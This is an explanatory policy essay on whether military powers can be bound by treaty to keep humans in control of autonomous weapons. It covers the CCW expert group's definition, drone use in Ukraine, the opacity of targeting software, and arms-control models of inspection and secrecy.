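# Can military powers be bound to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons?

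## Autonomous weapons, human control and the ways software is opaque

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. The term covers fairly old machines, such as munitions that circle over a battlefield until they pick up an enemy radar signal, and new ones, such as small, cheap drones whose software recognizes objects in a camera picture and steers the drone into them. Russia and Ukraine are testing these newer drones in combat. Many governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups want binding rules that would keep people in control of such attacks. Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions. A week of negotiation in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

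Rivalry between military powers is one obstacle to limiting autonomous weapons. Another is that the limit would have to cover how a weapon's software behaves. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can count the missiles inside. But a drone is autonomous if its software lets it attack without a person's order, and a photograph can't show that.

### What the definition covers

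The closest thing to an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 128-party treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties have set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft language for a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) characterizes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening at any of those stages. The delegates adopted this wording provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text is final until all of it is, and kept the right to change it or to exempt certain types of system.

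The delegates did not define "identify", "select" or "engage". On an ordinary reading, software identifies a target when it classifies something in the sensor's view as a tank or a person, selects it when it chooses it over others nearby, and engages it when it sends the weapon to attack. Two notes clarify that the characterization includes weapons whose parameters a person sets beforehand ("propane tanks, inside this square kilometre") and weapons that only destroy equipment, despite the word "lethal". The wording also refers to what a system *can* do, so read literally, it includes a drone with a self-targeting mode even when a pilot is flying it by hand.

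A remotely operated weapon also has no crew aboard, but it is not autonomous in the expert group's sense, because a human orders each attack from a distance. A drone that flies to preset coordinates isn't either, because a person chose the coordinates and the drone does not select a target itself. Software that analyzes images or other intelligence to recommend targets is even further from being autonomous, because a person then decides whether to attack and with what weapon. Whether that person evaluates the recommendation or just clicks to approve it is a serious question, but in both cases the software neither selects nor engages the target.

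People use the term "autonomous weapon" differently, which affects how they understand current wars. GIGA (2026), the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, lists the American Switchblade, a munition that loiters and then dives, as an autonomous weapon, but also classes it as having a human in the loop. The institute also describes heavy use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. Under the expert group's definition, a Switchblade attack that an operator ordered is not evidence of autonomy.

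### One drone, run three ways

The "loop" in this debate is the sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Take a small winged drone with a camera, a radio, an explosive charge and a computer that can recognize trucks.

A drone with a human *in the loop* is a remotely operated weapon with a recognition aid. The software outlines a truck on the operator's screen while the drone circles, and the drone dives only if the operator orders the attack. If the operator does nothing, or the radio link fails, it keeps circling until the battery runs down.

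With a human *on the loop*, the software selects the truck, alerts the operator and starts a countdown of perhaps ten seconds. The drone dives unless the operator cancels. GIGA calls this an ambiguous middle ground, because the supervisor has to watch, understand and override in real time, and control that exists in principle may prove illusory. An operator who supervises ten such drones and receives ten alerts at once has one second for each. The expert group's wording does not clearly settle whether such a drone is autonomous. An operator who lets the countdown run out has not intervened, which suggests that it is, but a government could argue that the power to cancel is intervention enough.

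When the human is *out of the loop*, the operator loads a search area and the category "truck" before launch and has no further role.

The airframe, camera and charge are the same in all three modes. If the operator says nothing, the drone holds in the first mode and attacks in the second. An order to cancel can still reach the drone in the second mode, but not in the third. If an enemy jams the radio of a drone with a human on the loop, the human is therefore out of the loop, unless the programmers made the drone abort whenever it loses the link.

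Many drones in Ukraine use "last mile" guidance, which Kramer (2026) describes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. A remote pilot selects the target, and software handles only the final stage of the attack. Such a drone counts as remotely operated rather than autonomous because a person chose the target. But the distinction is blurry. If the lock slips from a truck to a bus passing behind it, the software has selected a target that no person chose.

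### Use in combat up to late 2026

Statements from 2024 or earlier that such weapons do not yet exist are out of date. They were doubtful even at the time, because Israel's Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars, dates from the 1990s, and GIGA classes it as having the human out of the loop. The newer question is whether anyone has used camera-guided drones against people and places with the human out of the loop.

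The best-documented case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a drone that resembles a model airplane, hit a wall near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts interviewed by Kramer for The New York Times, operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and its software selected the specific target once it was close, most likely propane tanks. The drone did not reach that target because it failed to get around a building.

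Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, gives the investigators' evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The drone in the fatal attack was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the module, so the investigators could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate, as well as code that they said listed the kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

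This is strong evidence about the series of drones and somewhat weaker evidence about the one that killed civilians. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia recognized its module in their photographs, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreck of the fatal drone. The account of what the code contains depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Still, it is hard to find another explanation for the combination of radio silence, missing antennas and a list of target categories. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

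Ukraine does the same kind of testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until July 2026, said that Ukrainian forces were trying out systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted that no one had reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov's statement is good evidence that the tests take place, since he ran the ministry and had no obvious reason to invent them, but it doesn't show how well the systems work.

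Two other episodes remain in dispute. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has said that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal noted in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the claim and officially fields no such systems. If the claim is true, Ukraine killed with autonomous drones two years before the Zaporizhzhia attack.

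The older dispute concerns Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020, using drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do without a data link, but it did not establish that any had attacked in that mode, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer insisted that an operator must order each attack. News stories about the first killing by an autonomous weapon went well beyond what the panel had found.

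AI-assisted targeting, where a person still chooses the target, is far more common. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports that Fedorov announced an interceptor drone that automates 95% of the work of shooting down a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone, but its automatic guidance starts only after an operator has selected the target. Ukrainian drones that coordinate with one another are harder to classify. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes three that flew toward a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike without selecting the target, since people had already chosen the position. Small Wars Journal also classes the AI used in the Iran war as assisted, because American practice allows software to detect, identify or rank targets while a human makes the final decision. Activists at the November talks told the Associated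 Press that drones had struck independently in select instances, but that there had been no widespread rollout.

### Three senses of opacity

Suppose that two rivals have signed a treaty forbidding the out-of-the-loop mode, and that an inspector is standing in front of the truck-hunting drone.

Software can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret from inspectors. The owner may have a decent reason, since an enemy who knows how the recognition software works can look for ways to fool it. But the owner can choose to end the secrecy by handing over the code and the encryption key. Russia nearly handed them over by accident at Zaporizhzhia.

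Now suppose that the owner waives everything and gives the inspector the program, the training images and the neural network itself, which is a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The instruction that makes the drone wait for an order is probably conventional code, which a competent programmer can find and read. The network is harder to inspect. Kramer explains that traditional software follows rules that a person wrote, whereas a machine-learning system derives its own from patterns in data, so no one can fully predict what it might do. Neither the inspector nor the engineers who built the drone can work out from the numbers which bus, in which light, will be mistaken for a truck. The owner cannot waive this kind of opacity, called inscrutability, because the owner does not have an explanation to give.

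GIGA distinguishes predictability, meaning that a system behaves consistently and within expected bounds, from explainability, meaning that a person can follow the basis for a given targeting decision. Testing can establish some predictability but no explainability. If the inspector shows the network 10,000 independent scenes without trucks and it never reports one, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true rate of false reports is below about 3 in 10,000 for scenes like those in the test. The rate may be quite different in smoke or snow, or if an enemy paints buses.

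GIGA also worries about systems that keep learning during operations, because their behaviour can change after lawyers have approved them. The institute acknowledges that systems whose training ends before deployment don't have this problem. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have been this simpler kind. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it as a preprogrammed tool that had trained in virtual reality. How much the software's opacity matters also depends on the rule. Opacity makes it somewhat harder to check that a drone waits for an order, but much harder to check that it will never mistake a civilian for a soldier.

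Autonomous and remotely operated weapons can look exactly alike, so an inspector cannot count the autonomous ones by sight. Suppose a treaty allowed each side two hundred autonomous drones, and the inspector, satisfied about this one drone, found a thousand more identical ones in the hangar. The number that count toward the limit could be zero or all thousand, depending on a software file that the owner can replace after the inspector leaves. An article in Small Wars Journal makes the related point that military institutions buy hardware and write rules for it on the assumption that it will not change, although a software update a week later may significantly expand what it can do.

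The missing antennas in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage first made the Ukrainians suspicious. A drone with no radio and no fibre-optic cable cannot receive commands in flight, but an antenna doesn't prove that a human is in control. The drone may not use it, and a state with something to hide could fit antennas to all its autonomous drones. The computer is a poor clue too. The Insider reported in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) that Ukrainian intelligence had found the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Such a module can match landmarks to keep a missile on course, pick its target, or do both.

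### Laws of war and limits on arms

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, requires those who plan or order an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction), call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible precautions to spare civilians (precautions in attack). The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has provisionally agreed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that its obligations fall on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines.

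If the gas station in Zaporizhzhia served no military purpose, the people who programmed the route violated the duty of distinction before the drone took off, whatever its software did in the last seconds of flight.

An IHL rule of this kind governs attacks. It binds each side regardless of what the other does, and a breach usually comes to light afterwards, if at all, through an investigation or a trial. An arms control treaty governs the weapons themselves, limiting how many a state may build, own, test or deploy, in peacetime as well as in war. Each state gives up something useful because its rival does too, so each will want to know that the other is complying. The expert group's draft is mostly IHL but includes some arms control, such as an undertaking not to make or stockpile autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva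 Conventions already imposes a duty to check new weapons in advance, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not show anyone the result.

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave the classic answer to how sure a state must be that its rival is complying with a treaty. Defending the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the US Senate in 1988, Nitze called verification effective if a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. This standard does not require a state to catch every violation. A handful of experimental drones would hardly matter under a treaty judged by it, while three deaths at a gas station are a grave matter under IHL.

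Other states would notice a whole autonomous fleet, but perhaps not in time. A state that wants more missiles has to build them, which takes months or years and gives its rivals a chance to see it happening. A state that already owns ten thousand remotely operated drones with the right computer on board might only need to send out a software update to make them autonomous. But its commanders would be rash to rely on untested software, and tests can leave evidence. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainians had found a wreck with a camera, a minicomputer and no antenna before the attack of 6 July. They had that warning because Russia was testing on Ukrainian territory, and they could not have recovered a wreck from a test range inside Russia.

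## What military powers gain from secrecy and why monitoring can defeat an agreement

Under a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, a country like Russia or the United States would lose the advantages of attacking without waiting for a person, and foreign inspectors would learn how its weapons work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspection is usually the main obstacle to arms control, and their argument applies well to software.

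### Speed, jamming and numbers

A drone that hunts trucks loses little if a person takes ten seconds to approve the attack, because a truck rarely gets far in that time. But a missile flying at 900 metres a second that appears 20 kilometres from a ship arrives in about 22 seconds, so a ten-second decision uses almost half the time available to stop it. The disadvantage of waiting also depends on the enemy. If both sides wait for a human, neither falls behind, but once one side stops waiting, the other has a reason to follow. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared this pressure to stock trading, where people can't intervene within milliseconds and markets have had "flash crashes". He asked whether armies could have a "flash war". That danger gives rivals a common reason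 to slow down.

A military has little reason to hide how fast its weapons react, because an enemy who knows that a ship's defences react in a tenth of a second still has to get past them. The rule that triggers the reaction is more sensitive, because an enemy who knows it can use cheap targets to set off the defences until the ship runs out of interceptors.

Jamming can cut the radio link a person needs to order an attack. If jammers cut off 60 drones out of 100, and each has to wait for an order, those 60 attacks don't happen. A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone keeps a person in control without radio, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag. A drone that works alone has to carry its own computer. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that OpenAI's national security chief used this point to defend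 a company deal, arguing that a model available only through the cloud cannot go directly into a weapon.

An enemy may know that a drone has no radio and still be unable to jam it. But without a radio, no person can check a suspicious-looking truck before the drone attacks, so nobody corrects the mistake if a decoy fools the software. Attacking without a radio link therefore works best while the enemy doesn't know what fools the software.

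The third advantage is mass. If every drone needs a pilot, a thousand drones need a thousand pilots. Supervisors who only approve attacks can handle many more, but each attack gets less thought. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that someone who must approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. Over a twelve-hour shift, that person would have 43 seconds for each. Giving each target two minutes would take only three people if the decisions came evenly through the shift, and any army could supply that many. It would take two hundred if all thousand decisions came within the same ten minutes. Human control is therefore hard to staff mainly in large simultaneous attacks, which is also where autonomy is most attractive.

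A large drone fleet doesn't need to be secret to be useful either, because a rival who knows its size still has to face it. But the size of the fleet makes a leak about its software more damaging. Every drone may run the same neural network, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest, whereas a thousand pilots would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

### What an enemy could do with the software

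Suppose the enemy learns only that a drone looks for trucks and propane tanks. Crews can hide the tanks and put up plywood trucks, which helps a little. But with a copy of the drone's network, the enemy's engineers can test ten thousand decoy designs on their own computers before building any. They can also calculate which small changes to a picture most reduce the network's confidence that it contains a truck, and paint their trucks accordingly. From the conventional code around the network, they could learn how the drone behaves when it loses its link and how confident the network must be before the drone dives.

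The owner can't easily estimate how much such a disclosure would give away. Because the network is inscrutable, its own engineers may not know its blind spots, and an enemy who studies a copy for long enough may find them first. Coe and Vaynman mention earlier work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may hide its military strength, even if hiding it leads to war, because an opponent who knew of it would prepare countermeasures.

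This case for secrecy weakens once a war begins. A weapon that crosses the front carries its software to the enemy, as the drones at Zaporizhzhia did. Encrypting the software or retraining the network can make a captured copy less useful, but Russia can hardly expect to keep a network secret from Ukraine while repeatedly using it in attacks there. Secrecy is most useful in peacetime, before anyone has recovered a wreck, which is also when inspectors would ask to see the software.

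However, commanders want to know what their own weapons will do. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls predictability critical in weapons and generative AI highly unsuitable for them. Instead of outright bans, it recommends shared evaluation protocols and physical test ranges, which can reveal real-world failures that simulation alone can miss. Many governments have also promised that commanders will understand the AI they use. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, finds that the nature of the technology, off-the-shelf components and a lack of clear guidance are already making that promise hard to keep in Ukraine and Gaza.

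Armies want predictable weapons, and this is probably their best self-interested reason for restraint. It gives a general a reason to reject a drone that might attack friendly trucks. But it doesn't give the general a reason to share test results with a rival, who could use them to predict how the weapon will behave. Self-interest may therefore lead armies to test their weapons carefully while still refusing foreign inspections.

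### Coe and Vaynman's model

States often explain the lack of arms control by saying that the other side would cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting the other side inspect it. They use a model to try to explain why it doesn't.

The model has two players, state A, which worries about a rival's weapons, and state B, which might build them. They are bargaining over something both want, such as territory, and the bargaining repeats over many periods. Each period runs as follows:

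1. A either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of the disputed stake.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in new arms. The investment costs *c* and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once.
4. If B invested and failed, it can try again, but A may find out about the attempt. The probability of detection, τ, is higher if B is open than if A has only its own spies and satellites.

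B does best in a conflict if it has acquired the new arms. If B accepts monitoring, it may do worse in a conflict and A may do better, because inspectors learn things besides whether B is arming.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or fights. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A makes more generous offers, which it withdraws if it catches B cheating. When A relies on its own intelligence, such a deal can hold if

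δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *c*.

Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding arms costs and conflict, *G* is how much better off B would be with the new arms than under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses it if the programme succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The more B has to gain, the higher τ must be. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest sufficient τ the transparency requirement.

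If A's own intelligence falls short, B has to admit inspectors. A similar condition then applies with the higher τ, along with a second condition, the security requirement. The sum of what A could get by attacking with the knowledge its inspectors have gathered and what B could get by expelling them and arming must not exceed the value of a lasting peace. If it does, no division of the stake satisfies both, and one of them will break the deal. More access improves A's prospects in a fight, so the security requirement sets a maximum level of access. An agreement with inspections is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum that transparency requires.

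The model predicts that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, even if B could arm very fast and A could respond only slowly, because B could allow enough access to make secret cheating pointless. In the article's online appendix, Coe and Vaynman also show that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even though A already knows that B is arming. B does this to protect its chances in a conflict, so refusing inspections is poor evidence of a secret programme.

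The amount of monitoring an agreement needs also depends on how much a successful violation would shift the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because cheating on the ban would shift the balance more. For autonomous drones, the decisive violation would be a software update to the whole fleet.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

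Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's three cases, had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The same office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam Hussein, who lived in presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether they would endanger themselves by granting the inspectors' latest request. Washington mostly took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

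The tapes are good evidence that fear of exposure shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without that fear, full inspections would have prevented the war. This is harder to establish, because it assumes the United States was willing to leave Saddam in power once it was satisfied about the weapons, although it was trying to remove him. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes after sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

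In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships by treaty but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription turned citizens into reserves, so limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors. Britain objected to inspection, partly to hide its weakness. Its Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know it. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and British ministers feared that inspection would show the guarantee to be worthless.

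The British case matters for autonomous weapons because secrecy can protect a bluff. A government that has boasted about its drone swarms might refuse to let inspectors examine the software because they would see that it works badly.

Cold War officials described the problem in nearly the same terms as the model. In a 1951 report, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. A proposal for a freeze failed in 1964, but a similar one succeeded in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to better satellites, which let each side count missiles without entering the other's territory. Satellites weren't enough for the intermediate-range missiles under negotiation in the 1980s, which moved on trucks, often at night. The first round of those talks failed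 while the United States was proposing "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept themselves. The superpowers reached an agreement in 1987 after negotiators designed inspections that exposed less.

The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The monitoring trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since some of these rivals might have kept arming even if inspections had been harmless. The cases are stronger evidence that very different kinds of governments refused inspections they believed would weaken them, and sometimes agreed when those inspections became less revealing.

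Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state complied. But both sides must trust the inspector to report violations and keep spies out, and Iraq's experience is discouraging. Coe and Vaynman also expect better sensors to make agreements easier, though *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that a technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. A 2022 CNAS report on military AI adds that states need arms control most during intense rivalry or war, when they find it hardest to trust and coordinate with one another.

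### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Inspection access that is harmless for one technology can be ruinous for another. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on its physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. A treaty needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and each inspection reveals more about things besides the technology being inspected when integration is high.

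| | Specialized technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and most aircraft: limits that states check by spying or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

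Inspections can reveal more military secrets when a technology is integrated into a country's armed forces. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellite images can't show which it is for. States have let inspectors into such plants, where they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting satellites could reveal more, because by the 1980s armed forces used them for navigation, communications and targeting. Satellite technology also had both peaceful and hostile uses, since a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that the inspections it might need could create an unacceptable risk of disclosing information.

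Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and 29 episodes in which states did or didn't limit them. Agreements failed for nearly every technology in the dead zone, and the exception, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems. The pattern is persuasive, but only five technologies fall in that zone, and Vaynman and Volpe judged where each technology belonged. They left out technologies that only serve as components of weapons or improve weapons' performance, so AI is not among the 24. Their prediction that AI controls will fail extends the theory to a case their data did not test.

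Vaynman and Volpe explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets. Later it put missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept their conspicuous launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe say this change removed the problem of telling the two apart, independently of better satellites. Both developments surely helped. For autonomous weapons, though, changing the weapons themselves looks more promising than improving satellites. States could build remotely operated drones that look or behave differently from autonomous ones.

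Autonomous weapons currently fall in the dead zone, if Vaynman and Volpe's theory is adjusted to fit them. The theory considers how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones, whereas a treaty on human control would have to distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely operated ones. The two can look the same, and converting one to the other may need only a software update. Integration is also high. The type of computer module that guided the Molniya also appears in a Russian cruise missile, and the recognition software that finds trucks for one drone may do the same for other weapons.

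That classification could change if engineers put the code that waits for an order in a separate unit, which an inspector could perhaps check without seeing the recognition network. The weapon would then resemble nuclear technology, which is hard to distinguish from outside but possible to inspect without revealing much else. Vaynman and Volpe suggest another option, limiting what states do with a technology rather than what they possess. Other governments could then judge the effects of an attack instead of the source code, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

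### When light monitoring is enough

States sign some arms control agreements with hardly any monitoring. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them somewhat more common than wars between states. Some include extensive inspection, and others rely on states to report on themselves. She argues that agreements often follow a change of leader, mass protests or other political upheaval in one of the countries, because its rivals become less sure what it will do.

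The effect of this uncertainty depends on what the rivals believed before. States that already expected each other to show restraint may have managed without a written agreement. When they become less certain, they *hedge* by signing one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of notifications. Vaynman connects hedging with India and Pakistan, whose Lahore Declaration of 1999 followed changes of leadership in both countries. States that expected their rival to cheat would previously have signed nothing. If a change in the rival's politics gives them some hope, they may *risk* an agreement, but only with heavy monitoring.

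If this is right, light monitoring is a poor model for a first treaty on autonomous weapons between powers that expect each other to cheat. Those powers would want intrusive inspections, but the dead zone makes these the hardest to accept. Light monitoring could suit countries that already keep humans in control of their drones and want a written promise in case a neighbour's next government changes policy.

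### A numerical illustration

The example below uses invented numbers and a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model to show how the same treaty can fail with one method of inspection and succeed with another.

Suppose a state gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 15 from a detected one, both compared with complying. If *p* is the probability of detection, the expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p*, or 10 − 25*p*. This is zero at *p* = 0.4, so monitoring must catch at least 40% of violations to remove the expected gain from cheating.

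Suppose next that the agreement is worth 5 to each side before subtracting the loss from inspection. Let *a* be the level of access, scaled to equal the probability of detection. The loss from exposed secrets is *k* × *a*². This loss rises faster than access, which is plausible for drones because inspectors would learn little from counting them but a great deal from copying the network.

With full software inspection, *k* is 40, so access of 0.4 causes each state a loss of 40 × 0.16 = 6.4. This is more than the agreement is worth, and leaves each state 1.4 worse off than with no treaty. A less revealing method, perhaps one that checks only whether the drone waits for an order, has a *k* of 10. The same access then causes a loss of 1.6, and each state is 3.4 better off than with no treaty.

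Coe and Vaynman's two requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of access here. Access must be at least 0.4 to deter cheating. Under full inspection, the exposed secrets outweigh the benefits once access exceeds about 0.35, so no level meets both requirements. The less revealing method raises the maximum to about 0.71, so any level from 0.4 to about 0.71 works.

A better monitoring method can't make every treaty workable. An undetected violation might gain a state 40 instead of 10 if, for example, it updated its whole fleet just before a war. The chance of detection would then have to reach 40/55, or about 73%, and even the less revealing method would cause a loss of 5.3.

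The illustration includes only the inspected state's loss from an exposed secret. In the full model, the exposed secret also helps the inspecting state, which may then prefer fighting to keeping the deal, so agreement is harder than in the illustration.

### Politics inside states and unequal technology

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as one actor with one view of its interests. They argue that domestic fights over arms control are so difficult because hawks demand inspections that the other side cannot accept. But their own account of the 1987 missile treaty suggests that domestic politics matters more than they allow. The Soviet military had long resisted inspections, until the political leadership concluded that the generals were mostly covering up waste and incompetence. Inspections then looked less dangerous partly because political leaders, rather than the generals, were judging the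 danger.

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) study how states control the private experts they depend on for autonomous weapons. A company may want to keep its software from inspectors for commercial reasons, even if its government would accept inspection. A government may also value autonomous weapons because they put fewer of its own soldiers at risk and so reduce opposition to a war at home, an advantage that calculations of military balance leave out.

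The basic model also assumes that A never accuses B falsely. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, but that a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may still be punished. False alarms could be common with drones. From the ground, a remotely operated drone that loses its link just after the operator orders an attack may look exactly like one that chose its own target.

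Unequal technology is harder to deal with. In the illustration, suppose that the leading state's software is worth stealing, with a *k* of 40, while its rival's has a *k* of 10. At access of 0.4, the leader loses 1.4 from the treaty and the rival gains 3.4. If the rival made a concession worth 2 on another issue, both would gain. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for such bargains because the two states are already dividing a disputed stake. In practice, the leader would have to trust that its rival could not use what it learned through that access to catch up.

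A leader might also think that winning is worth more than any concession. An article in War on the Rocks notes that some past agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other was equally strong, and that this basis may be missing in an AI race that could end in a lasting monopoly. States can also use a treaty to gain a military advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists three aims of arms control, which are disarmament, stability and military advantage, and says that successful treaties have served several of them at once.

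The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, makes the suspicious version of this argument about China. NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in advanced AI models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. An American government that believed this would refuse limits on AI even if inspections had no drawbacks. But the argument is about AI in general and applies only partly to autonomous weapons. The computer in the Molniya cost a few hundred dollars, and a lead in the largest AI models may not give the United States much of a lead in small drones that recognize trucks.

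## Which rules on human control can be observed from outside

Rivals can accept a treaty more easily when inspectors need to see less, and how much they need to see depends on what the treaty forbids. Proposals for keeping people in control of autonomous weapons take roughly five forms. Outsiders could check compliance with some of them by examining wreckage and the places where weapons land. Checking the others requires evidence of what an officer knew or decided, which only the officer's own side has on record.

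### Five forms of rule

| Rule | What would show a breach | Who could have the evidence | Legitimate weapons it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon able to select and attack targets by itself | Targeting software in a weapon, or a test without an operator | The owner, or an enemy who recovers a wreck | Missile defences, anti-radar munitions, remotely operated drones with an unused autonomous mode |
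| A human decision for each attack | An attack that no person ordered | The attacker, and sometimes an enemy listening to its radio traffic | Missile defences facing many missiles at once |
| No targeting of people | Software that treats people as targets, or repeated attacks on people far from any military object | Enemy forces, survivors, journalists | Few, mainly automatic guns that guard borders or bases |
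| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Strikes outside the area, after the time limit or above the number | The side under attack, if it knows the limits | Defences that stay switched on for days, long-endurance munitions |
| Predictable effects | Poor test results that the commander knew about, or a lack of tests | The attacker | New weapons with little testing, systems that keep learning |

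A ban on the capability applies in peacetime, and a single recovered weapon could prove a breach. But it would also cover the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles. Sari (2026), a law professor at Exeter, notes that guns of this kind entered service in the early 1980s and that more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted the Phalanx. Those states are unlikely to scrap it. A treaty could exempt such guns by visible features, such as a fixed mount on a ship's deck. An exemption for "defensive" weapons would be much harder to police, because a drone that hunts trucks can also defend a border.

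The expert group chose a similarly broad definition. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the group's understanding for the record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a system's capability matters and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function. But outsiders can't observe whether an exception to the definition applies. A weapon falls within the definition if the people planning an attack have given it only a category of target, but apparently falls outside it if they have themselves identified the specific group of targets it is sent against, such as a particular formation.

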